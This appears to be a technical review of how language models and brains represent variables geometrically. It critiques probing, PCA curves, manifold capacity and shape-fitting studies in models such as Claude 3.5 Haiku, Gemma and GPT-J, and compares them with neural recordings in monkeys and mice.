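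The value near 1 calls for some caution because, as Yao and colleagues point out, angles between queries and keys depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. The dot products, which determine the attention, don't depend on that choice. Direct measurements of attention also support the rotation. Three boundary heads in one layer each attend most to the line break at a different distance from the end of the line. The model needs several heads because one of them gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Together, the heads' outputs form a curve that distinguishes all the relevant distances, with 92% of its variance in two components.

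Near the end of the network, the model represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary can then separate the words that fit on the line from those that don't. On real text, such a boundary predicted line breaks with a ranking score of 0.91 (guessing gives 0.5).

### Interventions on the count

Gurnee and colleagues first tested whether the model uses the curve by ablating the leading principal components of the centroids at one early layer. Predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. As a control, they ablated random subspaces of the same dimension.

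They then changed the count in the "aluminum" example. At three neighbouring early layers, they subtracted the centroid for 42 characters from the last token's activation, added the centroid for another count, and adjusted the token before it to match. Changing only the part of the activation inside the six-dimensional subspace changed whether the model broke the line. A similar swap in the two-dimensional subspace for the remaining characters also controlled the decision.

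These swaps are good evidence that the model uses the subspace, but weaker evidence that it uses the curve. Every centroid on the curve also lies in the subspace, so we would expect the same result if the model used the subspace but the curve didn't matter. Testing the curve separately requires moving activations off it, as experiments on steering along curves do. The rotation in the boundary heads is more direct evidence for the curve because it depends on how the counts are arranged inside the subspace.

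Another experiment disrupted the model's prediction of a line break by inserting the string "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line length. The string is a delimiter in files that record changes to code, and some of the counting heads attend to it there. In the prompt, it drew those heads' attention away from the existing line break and disrupted the prediction of a new one, which originally had a probability of 0.79. The researchers tried 180 two-character strings, and most left a line break as the top prediction. The few that disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols or delimiters, and the disruption correlated with how much they drew the heads' attention away from the existing line break.

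### Tidy centroids and weak probes in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the probing and PCA on models with public weights. The team wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and trained linear probes at every layer to predict the number of characters since the last line break. The table gives the results at each model's best layer.

| Model | Best layer | R² of the linear probe | Centroid variance in three components |
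|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.87 | 94% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97% |
| Pythia 160M | 3 | 0.74 | 95% |
| Pythia 410M | 6 | 0.72 | 97% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.49 | 98% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 79% |

Apart from GPT-2, the models with the most compact curves tend to have the weakest probes. Gemma 3 4B has the most compact curve of all, yet a linear probe explains only half the variance in its counts.

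The two columns can differ because averaging removes scatter that affects a probe. Each document gave at least ten lines, and a token is usually four or five characters long, so each centroid averages roughly 2,000 vectors or more. If the scatter is independent across vectors, averaging reduces its variance about 2,000-fold. Scatter strong enough to halve a probe's R², as in the earlier flat-circle example, would therefore be invisible in a plot of the centroids.

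The shape of the curve could also contribute. Even without scatter, a linear probe for position on a flat circle reaches an R² of only 0.61, as calculated earlier. The two explanations can't be separated using T-Tech's figures, but plotting individual activations around the curve would help. A lack of information in the model is a less likely explanation, because the Gemma 3 models that T-Tech tested predicted 64% to 75% of line breaks correctly, compared with 12% to 20% for the GPT-2 models.

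T-Tech also found sparse features that respond to limited ranges of positions, as in Haiku. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the subspace spanned by these features reproduces most of the centroid curve. But every line had the same maximum width of 150 characters, so the number of characters remaining is always 150 minus the count, and a probe for one is also a probe for the other. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this by varying the width. T-Tech describes its probing as correlational and reports no interventions.

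### Curves that PCA finds in any smooth sequence

A smooth curve in PCA can arise without a special code. Neuroscientists know this problem from recordings that change gradually over time, and Maxwell Shinn described it in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023). *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) explains Shinn's result that PCA produces wave-like components when signals vary smoothly in time or space, or are shifted copies of one another, even if nothing in the data oscillates.

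Neighbouring points in a smooth sequence resemble each other, so the largest differences are between distant parts. The first principal component typically rises or falls once from one end of the sequence to the other, like half a cosine wave, and the second is like a full wave. The two form an arch when plotted against each other. A third component adds another bend, and the result can look like part of a helix.

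*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (2016) illustrates the problem of shifted copies. Suppose every neuron produces the same bell-shaped signal z(t), but neuron i has its own strength aᵢ and a small time shift τᵢ. Then

response of neuron i ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢ τᵢ z′(t)

where z′ is the signal's rate of change. PCA finds one component that resembles the signal and another that resembles its rate of change. If one plots these two against each other, they trace a loop, although the neurons share only one signal.

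A meaningless curve, such as a random walk, can also have most of its variance in a few principal components. Suppose each of 150 centroids equals the previous one plus a step in a new random direction, in a space of several thousand dimensions. Component k then holds about 6/(π²k²) of the variance, so the first three components hold 83% and the first six hold 91%. A smoother random path would have even more of its variance in the first few components. The 95% that Gurnee and colleagues found in six components is therefore weak evidence for a special code by itself, and GPT-2's 79% in three is below the random walk's 83%.

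The same problem affects T-Tech's evidence for a helix. In the plane of the first two components, the centroids for Llama 3.1 8B turn by an average of 1.94 degrees per position. A straight-line fit to the angle has an R² of 0.98 and implies a full turn every 155 positions, which T-Tech notes is close to the line width. But an arch made of half a cosine wave and a full wave of equal size turns by an average of 1.81 degrees per position over the same range, and a straight-line fit to its angle has an R² of 0.99 and implies a full turn every 170 positions. If the first component is twice as large as the second, the average turn falls to about 1.6 degrees. One would therefore expect many smooth sequences of 150 points to have a period close to the line width.

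These arches are real features of the centroids, but they are evidence only that neighbouring values have similar representations. Karkada and colleagues derived this property from word statistics alone.

### Shapes that random concepts share

Unrelated concepts can also produce impressive geometry. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extended the linear representation hypothesis from contrasts such as male and female to categories such as animals. They found that categories in Gemma 2B form the corners of polytopes, the many-dimensional equivalents of triangles and pyramids. They also found that the vector for a broad concept such as "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between "mammal" and "animal".

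In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) found the same shapes when they reran the analysis on categories filled with random, unrelated words, and also when they replaced the model's unembedding matrix with an untrained random one. The results for emotion words were another warning sign, because the vectors for joy and sadness appeared perpendicular, when one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

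Golechha and colleagues explain the perpendicular vectors partly by a preprocessing step called whitening, which rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. This makes the vectors for different words as close to perpendicular as possible. Random vectors in many dimensions are already nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of typically about 0.02 in Gemma 2B's 2,048 dimensions. Polytopes are also expected, because a modest number of random points in such a space almost never includes one that lies inside the shape formed by the others.

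This critique concerns polytopes rather than smooth curves, and the two kinds of spurious geometry look very different in PCA. Unrelated centroids vary in nearly as many directions as there are points, while a smooth path varies mostly in a few. The table compares both with the counting studies, assuming 4,096 dimensions for the random points.

| 150 centroids | Variance in three components | Variance in six components |
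|---|---|---|
| Unrelated random points | about 3% | about 6% |
| Random walk | 83% | 91% |
| GPT-2 | 79% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | – | 95% |

The results for every model in the table are far from those for unrelated points, so the random-concept critique doesn't explain the counting curves. The random walk matches them much more closely.

### Controls for the counting curve

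Shuffling the labels or using random concepts is a good control for polytopes and other shapes that unrelated points can form, but it is too weak for curves because shuffling also destroys the similarity between neighbours. A better control for a curve is a random path with the same similarity between neighbouring points. If this path forms the same arch, the arch isn't evidence for a more specific code. Neither counting study reports this comparison, or one with an untrained copy of the model, which could show how much of the curve comes from the architecture.

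Testing probes on single held-out activations guards against structure that appears only after averaging. Haiku's results are good on this test, with linear probes recovering the character count from single activation vectors to within about five characters. Results vary among the open models and are poor for Gemma 3 4B.

In Haiku, the curve is unlikely to be tracking a related quantity instead, such as the number of tokens in the line. Gurnee and colleagues found that the early heads start from an estimate of about four characters per token, then adjust it up or down depending on whether the tokens they attend to are longer or shorter than average.

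Haiku's boundary heads also help distinguish its curve from a smooth arch. Gurnee and colleagues' appendix shows heads that shift the count curve in opposite directions relative to the width curve, and one head that keeps the two curves aligned. A linear map can shift a wave along itself only if the representation contains both its sine and its cosine, as a circle or a helix does. The arch from a random walk has only one of the two at each frequency, so no linear map can shift it exactly along itself. Gurnee and colleagues add that the rippled curves from their simulation generally can't be shifted this way either.

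## Language models in which decoding and geometry disagree

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, probes recover the character count, the counts lie on a curve, and attention heads use that curve. Results for other variables in language models are less consistent. For some, a probe works but no clusters are visible. For others, a shape fits well but seems to come from a different variable. These disagreements can come from the model or from the method a researcher uses to look for structure.

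### Classes that a plot doesn't separate

In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) gave Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, 85 statements based on 17 philosophical cases. Some were contradictions, such as a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle. Others were paradoxes such as "This sentence is false", open questions about identity, or coherent controls. A linear probe at layer 18 distinguished coherent statements from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 0.79 on cases held out of training. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing gives 0.5. Classifiers given only the length or wording of the statements scored at most 0.54.

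However, the four kinds of statement did not form four clusters in a plot of the first two principal components, although these components accounted for 74% of the variance at that layer. Part of the mismatch arises because the plot shows four labels while the probe predicts only two. Gemma also classified 58 of the 85 statements as paradoxes, including half of the contradictions, so there was little reason to expect a cluster for each kind.

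The other part comes from PCA, which does not use the labels. At layer 12, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance and tracked the length of the activation vector almost perfectly. When Lee scaled all vectors to the same length, the first component's share fell to 26%. A plot of the original activations would therefore have shown little besides their length.

This fits the first of the four meanings of "no clean structure", in which a variable accounts for little of the variance, although Lee did not directly measure how much coherence accounts for. The study is better evidence about plots than about a concept of impossibility, because Lee made no interventions and every coherent statement was a control, so the probe may have detected something else that distinguishes the controls.

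### A few dimensions, once the labels are known

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) seems to find the opposite. The study looked for signs that language models represent whether an answer is correct. It recorded activations at the last token of correct and incorrect answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which cover common misconceptions. The 11 models ranged from 124 million to 14 billion parameters.

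Instead of PCA, they used partial least squares (PLS), which picks the directions that covary most strongly with the label. They then trained classifiers on the first direction, the first two, and so on up to 32. In every model, the score peaked at 2 to 8 directions and then declined. The table gives scores for the smallest and largest models. The scores measure how well the classifier ranks correct answers above incorrect ones (guessing gives 0.5). The last column is for a probe trained on the whole activation vector with a penalty on large weights.

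| Model | 1 direction | 2 | 3 | 8 | 32 | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that the signal is 2- to 8-dimensional. They infer this from the decline in the probe's performance as PLS directions are added, because if the signal were spread over many directions, adding more should have done no harm. But in GPT-2, the probe on all 768 dimensions did better than the best PLS subspace, so the decline can't mean that the remaining directions contain nothing useful. The later PLS directions probably fit chance patterns in the training labels. In an appendix, Cho and colleagues themselves attribute the drop above 16 dimensions to overfitting.

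The number is also low partly because correctness has only two values, and therefore two centroids, which span only a line. A linear probe for any yes-or-no variable uses a single direction, and the first PLS direction is the difference between the two class means after rescaling the coordinates, so the method would find a low-dimensional signal even for the faint XOR in the earlier example.

In their comparison of classifiers, assigning each activation to the nearer of the two class centroids worked about as well as a linear probe, and curved boundaries gave no improvement. Giving each class two or three centroids lowered the score by 1.3 to 2.4 percentage points. This suggests that the classes are similarly shaped clouds that differ mainly in position, rather than several separate clusters or one cloud wrapped around another.

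The interventions suggest that this difference affects the model's output. In Qwen2-7B, adding the probe direction to the activations during generation lowered the error rate from 56% to 52%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 61%. Random directions barely changed it. Cho and colleagues also used distributed alignment search, which trains a subspace so that swapping its contents between a correct and an incorrect example flips the prediction. In the five models they tested, the best subspace had between one and five dimensions. This is evidence that five dimensions are enough, but not that the model uses only five. In four of the models, 32-dimensional subspaces scored lower, probably because they are difficult to train, since extra directions that have no effect should not lower the score.

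Without labels, the structure is mostly undetectable. Label-free features of the activations scored only 0.51 to 0.62. Contrast-consistent search, an unsupervised method, did better in some models because it uses information about which statements form opposing pairs. It scored 0.85 in Mistral-7B but only 0.54 in GPT-2. Cho and colleagues and Lee therefore describe much the same situation, in which a difference between class means can be easy to find with labels but very hard to find without them.

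The simple low-dimensional picture also holds only within a dataset. A probe trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on average across three other question sets, and did worse than chance on a fourth, HaluEval. A probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.99 there, and its direction was almost perpendicular to that of the TruthfulQA probe. Each dataset could have its own low-dimensional signal while the signals together span more dimensions. The HaluEval probe may also be partly detecting how the incorrect answers were written. Training on several datasets at once raised the average score on an unseen one to between 0.73 and 0.91 in five instruction-tuned models, so in these models the datasets share some structure. The GPT-2 models gained at most 5 points.

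### How quiet the concept directions are

If many concepts lie along low-variance directions, plots will often miss them. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, argue that language models typically represent many concepts this way. They took word pairs for 27 concepts, such as male–female and country–capital, and for each concept averaged the differences between the paired words' final-layer activations.

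Researchers ranked directions by the variance of the unembedding matrix, which turns final activations into word scores. They then measured how much of that variance the top directions must cover before they contain half of a concept vector's squared length. The average over 17 models was 93%, compared with 76% for random vectors. By this measure, concept vectors lie disproportionately in directions along which the vocabulary varies little.

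This measure uses the variance of the vocabulary, which can differ from that of the activations, so the result is only indirect evidence for the first meaning of "no clean structure". The pattern also varies between models. In Llama-3.2-3B, concept vectors lay no further into the low-variance directions than random vectors did, and in OLMoE-1B-7B they lay less far into them than random vectors.

Acharya and colleagues recognised that subtraction could produce the effect, because it cancels whatever two paired words have in common. They therefore repeated the analysis with sparse-autoencoder features and linear probes, which involve no subtraction. They used a signed score that is more negative the more a vector lies in low-variance directions. Random vectors in Qwen2.5-3B score −0.175 rather than zero, so the probe directions, at −0.185, are only slightly more negative than random vectors.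 The subtracted vectors score −0.272. Most of the effect therefore disappears without subtraction, at least in this model.

A two-dimensional plot can miss a direction even if that direction isn't confined to low-variance dimensions. In 2,048 dimensions, a random direction has on average 2/2,048 of its squared length in any given plane. If two class means differ along such a direction, a plot of that plane shows them about 3% as far apart as they are in the full space.

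The proposed reason that concepts are hidden in this way is that syntax occupies the high-variance directions. Acharya and colleagues trained part-of-speech classifiers on the top and bottom tenth of directions by variance. The top tenth gave higher accuracy in six of eight models, but by at most 5 percentage points, and the bottom tenth gave higher accuracy in both Qwen 2.5 models. Accuracy was 51% to 64% in either subspace and 78% to 86% on the full activations, so grammatical information is spread widely. In a steering test, changes along the top directions disrupted predictions more than changes along the bottom ones in three of five models. These results support at most a tendency for syntax and concepts to occupy separate directions.

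### Separability that rises and falls

The studies of coherence and correctness found more or less structure depending on how they looked at the activations. A different approach is to keep the method fixed and follow a variable while the model works. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this with manifold capacity, a measure from computational neuroscience. They treat the activations with the label "true" as one cloud and those with "false" as another. If a random projection to a few dimensions is usually enough to keep the clouds linearly separable, capacity is high. If separating them takes many dimensions, it is low:

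capacity = 2 / N*

where 2 is the number of classes and N* is the smallest number of random dimensions that still allows linear separation.

N* is the average squared length of a standard Gaussian random vector after projection onto a cone. The cone contains every weighted sum, with non-negative weights, of the activation vectors after those in one class are multiplied by −1. When the classes are far apart relative to the variation within them, all the vectors point in similar directions after this sign change, so the cone is narrow and N* is small. N* can be fractional because it is an average.

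Capacity can fall while a probe remains perfect. For example, let the first coordinate be 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and let every other coordinate be s or −s with equal probability, independently of the class. The first coordinate always determines the class.

| Other coordinates | R² of the linear probe | Participation ratio | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| One, with s = 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
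| One, with s = 10 | 1 | 1.02 | 1.39 |
| Ten, with s = 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.19 |

The probe uses only the first coordinate, but a random projection mixes it with the others. Capacity therefore depends on how large the class difference is relative to the other variation. It resembles reverse R² in this respect, but measures separation rather than explained variance.

Capacity is above zero even for meaningless labels. For 256 perpendicular vectors, N* is 128 whatever the labels are, which matches Cover's limit of two random points per dimension and gives a capacity of about 0.016. Chun and colleagues see an advantage in capacity needing no training or held-out data, but this also means that a measured value must be compared with a baseline for random labels.

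In one experiment, Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, an open-weight model, evaluated nested logical expressions step by step. An expression with five levels has 31 intermediate values, each true or false. The model got all of them right in 251 of 256 expressions. When it had to answer immediately, it got 59% of the final answers right, barely better than guessing.

At layer 20, the capacity for a given value rose sharply just before the model wrote that value, then fell back towards the random baseline. It rose again, though less, when the model needed the value for the next level of the expression. However, newly trained linear probes still decoded the value with over 90% accuracy while the model computed the next two values.

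The cloud stayed low-dimensional as capacity fell. Chun and colleagues estimated its intrinsic dimension from the distances between nearest neighbours and its linear dimension from the participation ratio, and both stayed near 10 throughout the reasoning. This again suggests the first meaning, in which other variables come to dominate the variance, rather than either of the meanings that involve high dimension. However, the participation ratio can't rule out extra directions with little variance, because these hardly affect it.

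Chun and colleagues interpret high capacity as a sign that information is ready for use, and high probe accuracy as a sign only that the model has retained it. Part of their evidence comes from prompts that told the model to replace the logic of each step with asterisks. The capacity for the earlier values still rose when the model needed them, so the rise doesn't depend on writing those values out. They found a similar pattern when the model had to decide from a short description whether a person met a set of criteria, and in other models, including some that performed much worse.

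The model may still be able to use a value when its capacity is low. Chun and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, and a later layer could read a faint direction just as a probe does. They also found that attention from one step to an earlier value correlates with that value's capacity, at 0.72 for the values the step directly depends on. They suggest that the model attends more to values that are still separable. But they measured capacity at the position that attends to the value, so attention may have made the value separable by copying it there.

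The direction that separates true from false also changes. The direction when the model first computes a value and the direction when it later reuses that value were mostly perpendicular. Training a new probe at every step hides this change, because each probe learns whatever direction works at that step. Accuracy can therefore stay steady while the representation changes. Chun and colleagues applied the same measure at each step, so the rise and fall in capacity is better evidence of a change in the model than the absence of clusters in a single plot.

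### Shapes that come from another variable

A clear shape can also mislead, because when two variables are related, as the digits in a calculation are, one may seem to have a shape that belongs to the other. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, tested for this in GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark had earlier reported that these three models represent numbers on a helix.

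The models added and multiplied numbers from 0 to 99. Kumar and colleagues analysed the activations at the final equals sign, using only problems the model answered correctly. They considered 108 concepts, including the digits of each number, the carries and the column sums. A case is one concept in one model at one of five layers, which gives 1,620 cases. They repeated the analysis after two kinds of preprocessing, and the later counts pool all three versions.

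| Test | What a case must show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | Centroids differ more than they would with shuffled labels | 1,445 of 1,620 |
| Shaped | A named shape explains the activations better than a smooth curve | ribbon or torus best in 1,438 of 1,457 |
| Owned | Evidence for the shape grows when related concepts are removed | 253 of 1,330 |
| Used | Ablating the shape's directions changes the answer's logit | about 42% of 1,330 |
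| All four | The strictest grade of evidence for the shape, plus the other three tests | 46 of 1,330 |

"Decodable" has a weaker meaning here than in the rest of the probing literature. Kumar and colleagues computed the directions along which the centroids vary and kept those with more variance than in 99% of 1,000 shuffles. They counted a case as decodable if at least one direction remained, and did not require accuracy on held-out problems. With thousands of problems, even a slight difference between centroids can pass this test. Most of the 175 failures had too few examples to test, and only 20 failed the shuffling test.

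The probe subspaces had a median of nine dimensions. The centroids of ten digits can span at most nine directions, so for a digit, nine means only that every available direction differed from chance. Because a digit is a single number, using this many directions seems to fit the second meaning of "no clean structure", though some of them may contribute very little. Most pairs of concepts also had overlapping subspaces, about 80% in addition and 90% in multiplication.

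For the second test, Kumar and colleagues compared six named shapes by the probability that each assigns to the observed activations. A ribbon, which they define as a helix whose radius changes with the value, usually won. The runner-up was a torus, here a combination of two circles with different periods. A shape counted as selected if it beat a generic curve by at least 5 nats, a factor of about 150 in probability.

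The ribbon is also the most flexible shape on the list. It has five adjustable features, and the circle and the ordinary helix are special cases of it. The generic curve, a cubic, has only three. The method penalises unused flexibility, but with thousands of problems this penalty is small compared with even a minor improvement in fit. A ribbon might therefore also score best on a smooth, non-periodic path with more bends than a cubic can follow. A random path would be a stricter baseline, both here and for the counting curves.

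### What "owned" leaves out

To decide whether a shape belongs to a concept, Kumar and colleagues listed related concepts in advance and projected their subspaces out of the activations. They then fitted the shape again and compared its advantage over the cubic before and after:

Δ = (advantage before removal) − (advantage after removal)

The shape counts as the concept's own only if Δ is negative, meaning the evidence for the shape grew. A Δ of zero counts as inherited, even if the removal took nothing away. This rule did not affect the results, because the Δ closest to zero was 1.51 nats away.

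Requiring the evidence to grow matters much more. Kumar and colleagues kept the estimated noise fixed when they refitted the shape, so the shape's advantage depends on the size of the activations' coordinates. If removing the related concepts leaves a perfect ribbon at half its original size, the part of the advantage that depends on the coordinates falls to a quarter, Δ is positive, and the ribbon counts as inherited even though it kept its shape. Removing the related concepts took away 85% to 89% of the variance on average for the six main concepts in each task, so many surviving shapes could be counted as inherited for this reason. The 81% of shapes that count as inherited therefore can't all be shapes that disappear without the related concepts.

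Some concepts almost inevitably fail the test because of how arithmetic works. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer depends only on the product of the last digits, 3 × 7 = 21. Each centroid for the answer's last digit is therefore an average of centroids for such products, so removing the products' subspace removes the digit's centroids too. Accordingly, none of the 217 cases for answer digits and carries passed. Conversely, a concept can wrongly pass if the list of related concepts omits the one that its shape comes from.

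Despite these problems, the test identifies some shapes that the listed concepts can't explain. In layer 20 of GPT-J, the sum of the two tens digits forms a ribbon. Removing both digits took away 70% of its variance, yet the evidence for the ribbon nearly doubled. Ablating the ribbon's directions lowered the model's accuracy on addition by 35.5 points.

### Use without ownership

Owned and inherited shapes affected the answer about equally often, in 41% and 42% of cases. Whether a shape is owned or inherited is therefore a poor predictor of whether the model depends on those directions. An inherited shape can affect the answer because the concept it comes from does.

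Only 46 cases passed all four tests, mostly because the tests combine several strict criteria. Requiring the strictest grade of shape evidence alone excluded 911 of the 1,330 cases. If that grade, ownership and use were independent, about 33 cases would pass all three. The 46 cases cover only 26 different combinations of model, task, layer and concept, because some passed under more than one kind of preprocessing.

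When Kumar and colleagues ablated the whole probe subspace, accuracy fell by 12.6 percentage points on average. Ablating only the shape's directions (at most five) lowered it by 7.7 points, or 61% as much. This share was 70% for addition in GPT-J but only 32% in Llama. In a patching test on the main concepts, copying the components along the shape's directions from another problem raised the logit of that problem's answer by about 1.0 on average, compared with 1.7 for the whole probe subspace.

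Like the swaps in Haiku, these interventions test the subspace and not the ribbon or torus within it. Kumar and colleagues compared each subspace with random ones of the same size, which normally contain very little of the activations' variance. A stronger control would ablate the same number of leading directions from inside the probe subspace, chosen without regard to the fitted shape. If that did as much damage, the 61% would be little evidence about the shape.

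Comparing layers separates decoding from use more clearly. Without preprocessing, probes could decode the main concepts in 179 of 180 cases, including those at layer 4 of each model. But ablating the probe subspaces at layer 4 changed accuracy by less than two points, while the same ablation at layer 14 of GPT-J lowered accuracy on addition by 53 points. The early activations at the equals sign evidently contain arithmetic information that the model either doesn't use or can recover from elsewhere.

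## Recordings from brains

Neuroscientists had this dispute before anyone probed a language model. In a brain recording, the counterpart of an activation vector is the list of the recorded neurons' firing rates in a short time window, so each window is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Unlike an activation vector, the list covers only a small sample of the cells involved and varies between repeats of the same stimulus.

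### Neurons that respond to combinations

Physiologists have traditionally looked for neurons with one clear role, such as responding to a particular object. In the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain involved in working memory and planning, many neurons respond to several aspects of a task at once, which is called mixed selectivity. Mixed selectivity is linear if the response is a sum of separate contributions from each aspect, and nonlinear if the effect of one aspect depends on another, as with the AND coordinate in the earlier XOR example.

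In 2013 Mattia Rigotti and colleagues argued that this apparent disorder is useful. They analysed recordings of 237 prefrontal neurons from two monkeys that had to remember two objects and the order in which they appeared. In some blocks of trials the monkeys had to recognise the sequence, and in others they had to recall it by looking at the objects in the right order. Four possible first objects, three remaining second objects and two tasks gave 24 conditions. One neuron responded to a particular first object more strongly in the recognition task. Another responded mostly to two of the second objects, but only in the recall task and only after one particular first object.

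To test whether such combinations carry information, the researchers added noise that equalised each neuron's average response in the two tasks but preserved the differences between individual conditions. No single neuron's average response then distinguished the tasks, but a linear decoder applied to the whole population could still distinguish them, and its accuracy improved with more neurons.

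They then estimated the linear dimension by counting how many labellings of the 24 conditions a linear classifier could learn. It could learn essentially all of the 2^24 (about 17 million) possible labellings, which corresponds to the maximum of 24 dimensions. Simulated neurons that each responded to only one aspect gave fewer than eight dimensions. When responses are sums of separate contributions from each aspect, they can span at most 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 dimensions around the mean, regardless of the number of neurons. The estimate of 24 is partly an extrapolation, because Rigotti and colleagues enlarged the population by adding copies of recorded neurons with their object labels swapped.

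When the monkeys made mistakes in the recall task, the dimension of the neural responses dropped, mainly because their nonlinear part weakened. Yet a decoder trained on correct trials identified both objects just as accurately on error trials. Success therefore correlated with the dimension but not with how accurately the objects could be decoded. The drop may not have caused the errors, since a lapse of attention, for example, could have caused both.

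Later recordings differ on how common such neurons are. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* (2022) reports only limited nonlinear selectivity in both areas it compares. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) found mixed responses in people playing a chase game. Their hippocampal neurons tracked the positions of the player, prey and predator, as well as the direction of gaze. Even weak nonlinear selectivity could make many combinations decodable, as in the XOR example.

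### Training on some conditions and testing on others

If a decoder can learn every labelling of the conditions, its success on one labelling reveals little about how the brain organises the conditions. In 2020 Silvia Bernardi and colleagues used two measures to address this problem. Shattering dimensionality is the proportion of two-way splits of the conditions that a linear decoder can learn. In practice, researchers usually average the decoder's accuracy over only the splits into equal halves. Cross-condition generalisation is a decoder's accuracy on conditions absent from its training.

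*Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* (2024) illustrates the second measure with red and blue circles and triangles. A decoder learns to distinguish the shapes using only red stimuli and is then tested on blue ones.

To see how the two measures can disagree, consider a neural response with three coordinates. The first is 1 for circles and −1 for triangles, the second is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and the third is a constant d times the product of the first two. The table assumes no noise and a decoder with the smallest weights that separate red circles from red triangles.

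| d | Participation ratio | Equal splits that are decodable | Accuracy for shape on blue stimuli |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 of 3 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2.45 | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| 1 | 3 | 3 of 3 | 50% |

An ordinary probe trained on all four stimuli decodes shape perfectly in every row. But with d = 1, a decoder trained only on red stimuli performs at chance on blue ones, because the third coordinate cancels the first, as in the earlier XOR example. With d = 0, shape has the same direction for both colours, as the subspace account requires, but no linear decoder can recover the combination of shape and colour.

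The middle row has both advantages, and Bernardi and colleagues reported a compromise of this kind in monkeys. Activity in the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus represented several task variables in a form that generalised to unseen conditions, and a linear decoder could still read out many other splits of the conditions.

Cross-condition generalisation can change while a variable stays decodable. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (2026) compared how strongly neurons distinguished two contexts when one pair of colours signalled them and when another pair did. Early in training, the neurons' context preferences with one pair did not carry over to the other (correlation −0.15, not significantly different from zero). After learning, the correlation was 0.37, and a decoder trained on one pair worked on the other. The geometry can also change within a trial. In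 *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* (2024), prefrontal activity first represented numbers together with details such as their order, then shifted to a low-dimensional code for "same" or "different" that generalised to new pairs of numbers.

The test also applies to curves. *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation* (2025) describes a decoder that learns to separate top from bottom on the left half of a ring and is then tested on the right half. It succeeds if the ring is flat and does worse if the ring bends through extra dimensions. On the 20-frequency loop, the direction from the mean bottom point to the mean top point on the left is almost perpendicular to the corresponding direction on the right, with a cosine similarity of 0.01. In the paper's experiment, high-frequency stimulation that interfered with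 output from the cerebellum raised the dimension of cortical activity before movements and reduced generalisation.

A high score is good evidence that a variable has a consistent direction, but the brain may not have created that direction. Red and blue circles already resemble each other as images, so a decoder trained on pixels might also generalise from one colour to the other.

### A spectrum with no cut-off

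If a few variables dominated activity in the visual cortex, the variance of its principal components should drop sharply after the first few. In 2019 Carsen Stringer and colleagues looked for such a drop in recordings of about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice viewing 2,800 natural images. Each image appeared twice, and they kept only the variance shared by both showings, because random noise differs between them.

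The variance of the nth component was roughly proportional to 1/n, a pattern known as a power law, with no sharp drop. If this held exactly for 2,800 components, the first three would contain 22% of the variance, and reaching 80% would take about 500. In the random walk used earlier as a baseline for counting curves, the first three components contain 83% of the variance.

Natural images also follow a power law, but the neural power law persisted after Stringer and colleagues removed the one in the images. They proved that for stimuli described by k parameters, a smooth code needs variances that eventually fall faster than 1/n^(1 + 2/k). If the variances fell more slowly, the code would be rough, and tiny changes in an image could dominate the response. The exponent approaches 1 when k is large, so the mouse visual cortex seems to spread its responses over nearly as many dimensions as smoothness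 allows. Stimuli with fewer parameters gave steeper spectra, as the theorem predicts.

*Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (2022) found an exponent close to 1 in monkeys too, though from only 166 neurons. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2025) found a power law in people, contrary to theories that the visual system gradually compresses images into a low-dimensional subspace. The exact exponent is less certain than the long tail. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* notes that this geometry is hard to estimate from noisy recordings with more neurons than trials.

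### Low intrinsic dimension from ordinary neurons

Neural activity can have a long tail of principal components even when the brain represents only a few variables. Many neurons have bell-shaped tuning curves. A head-direction cell, for example, fires most when the animal faces one direction and less as the head turns away. De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, calculated the shape formed by the combined activity of such neurons.

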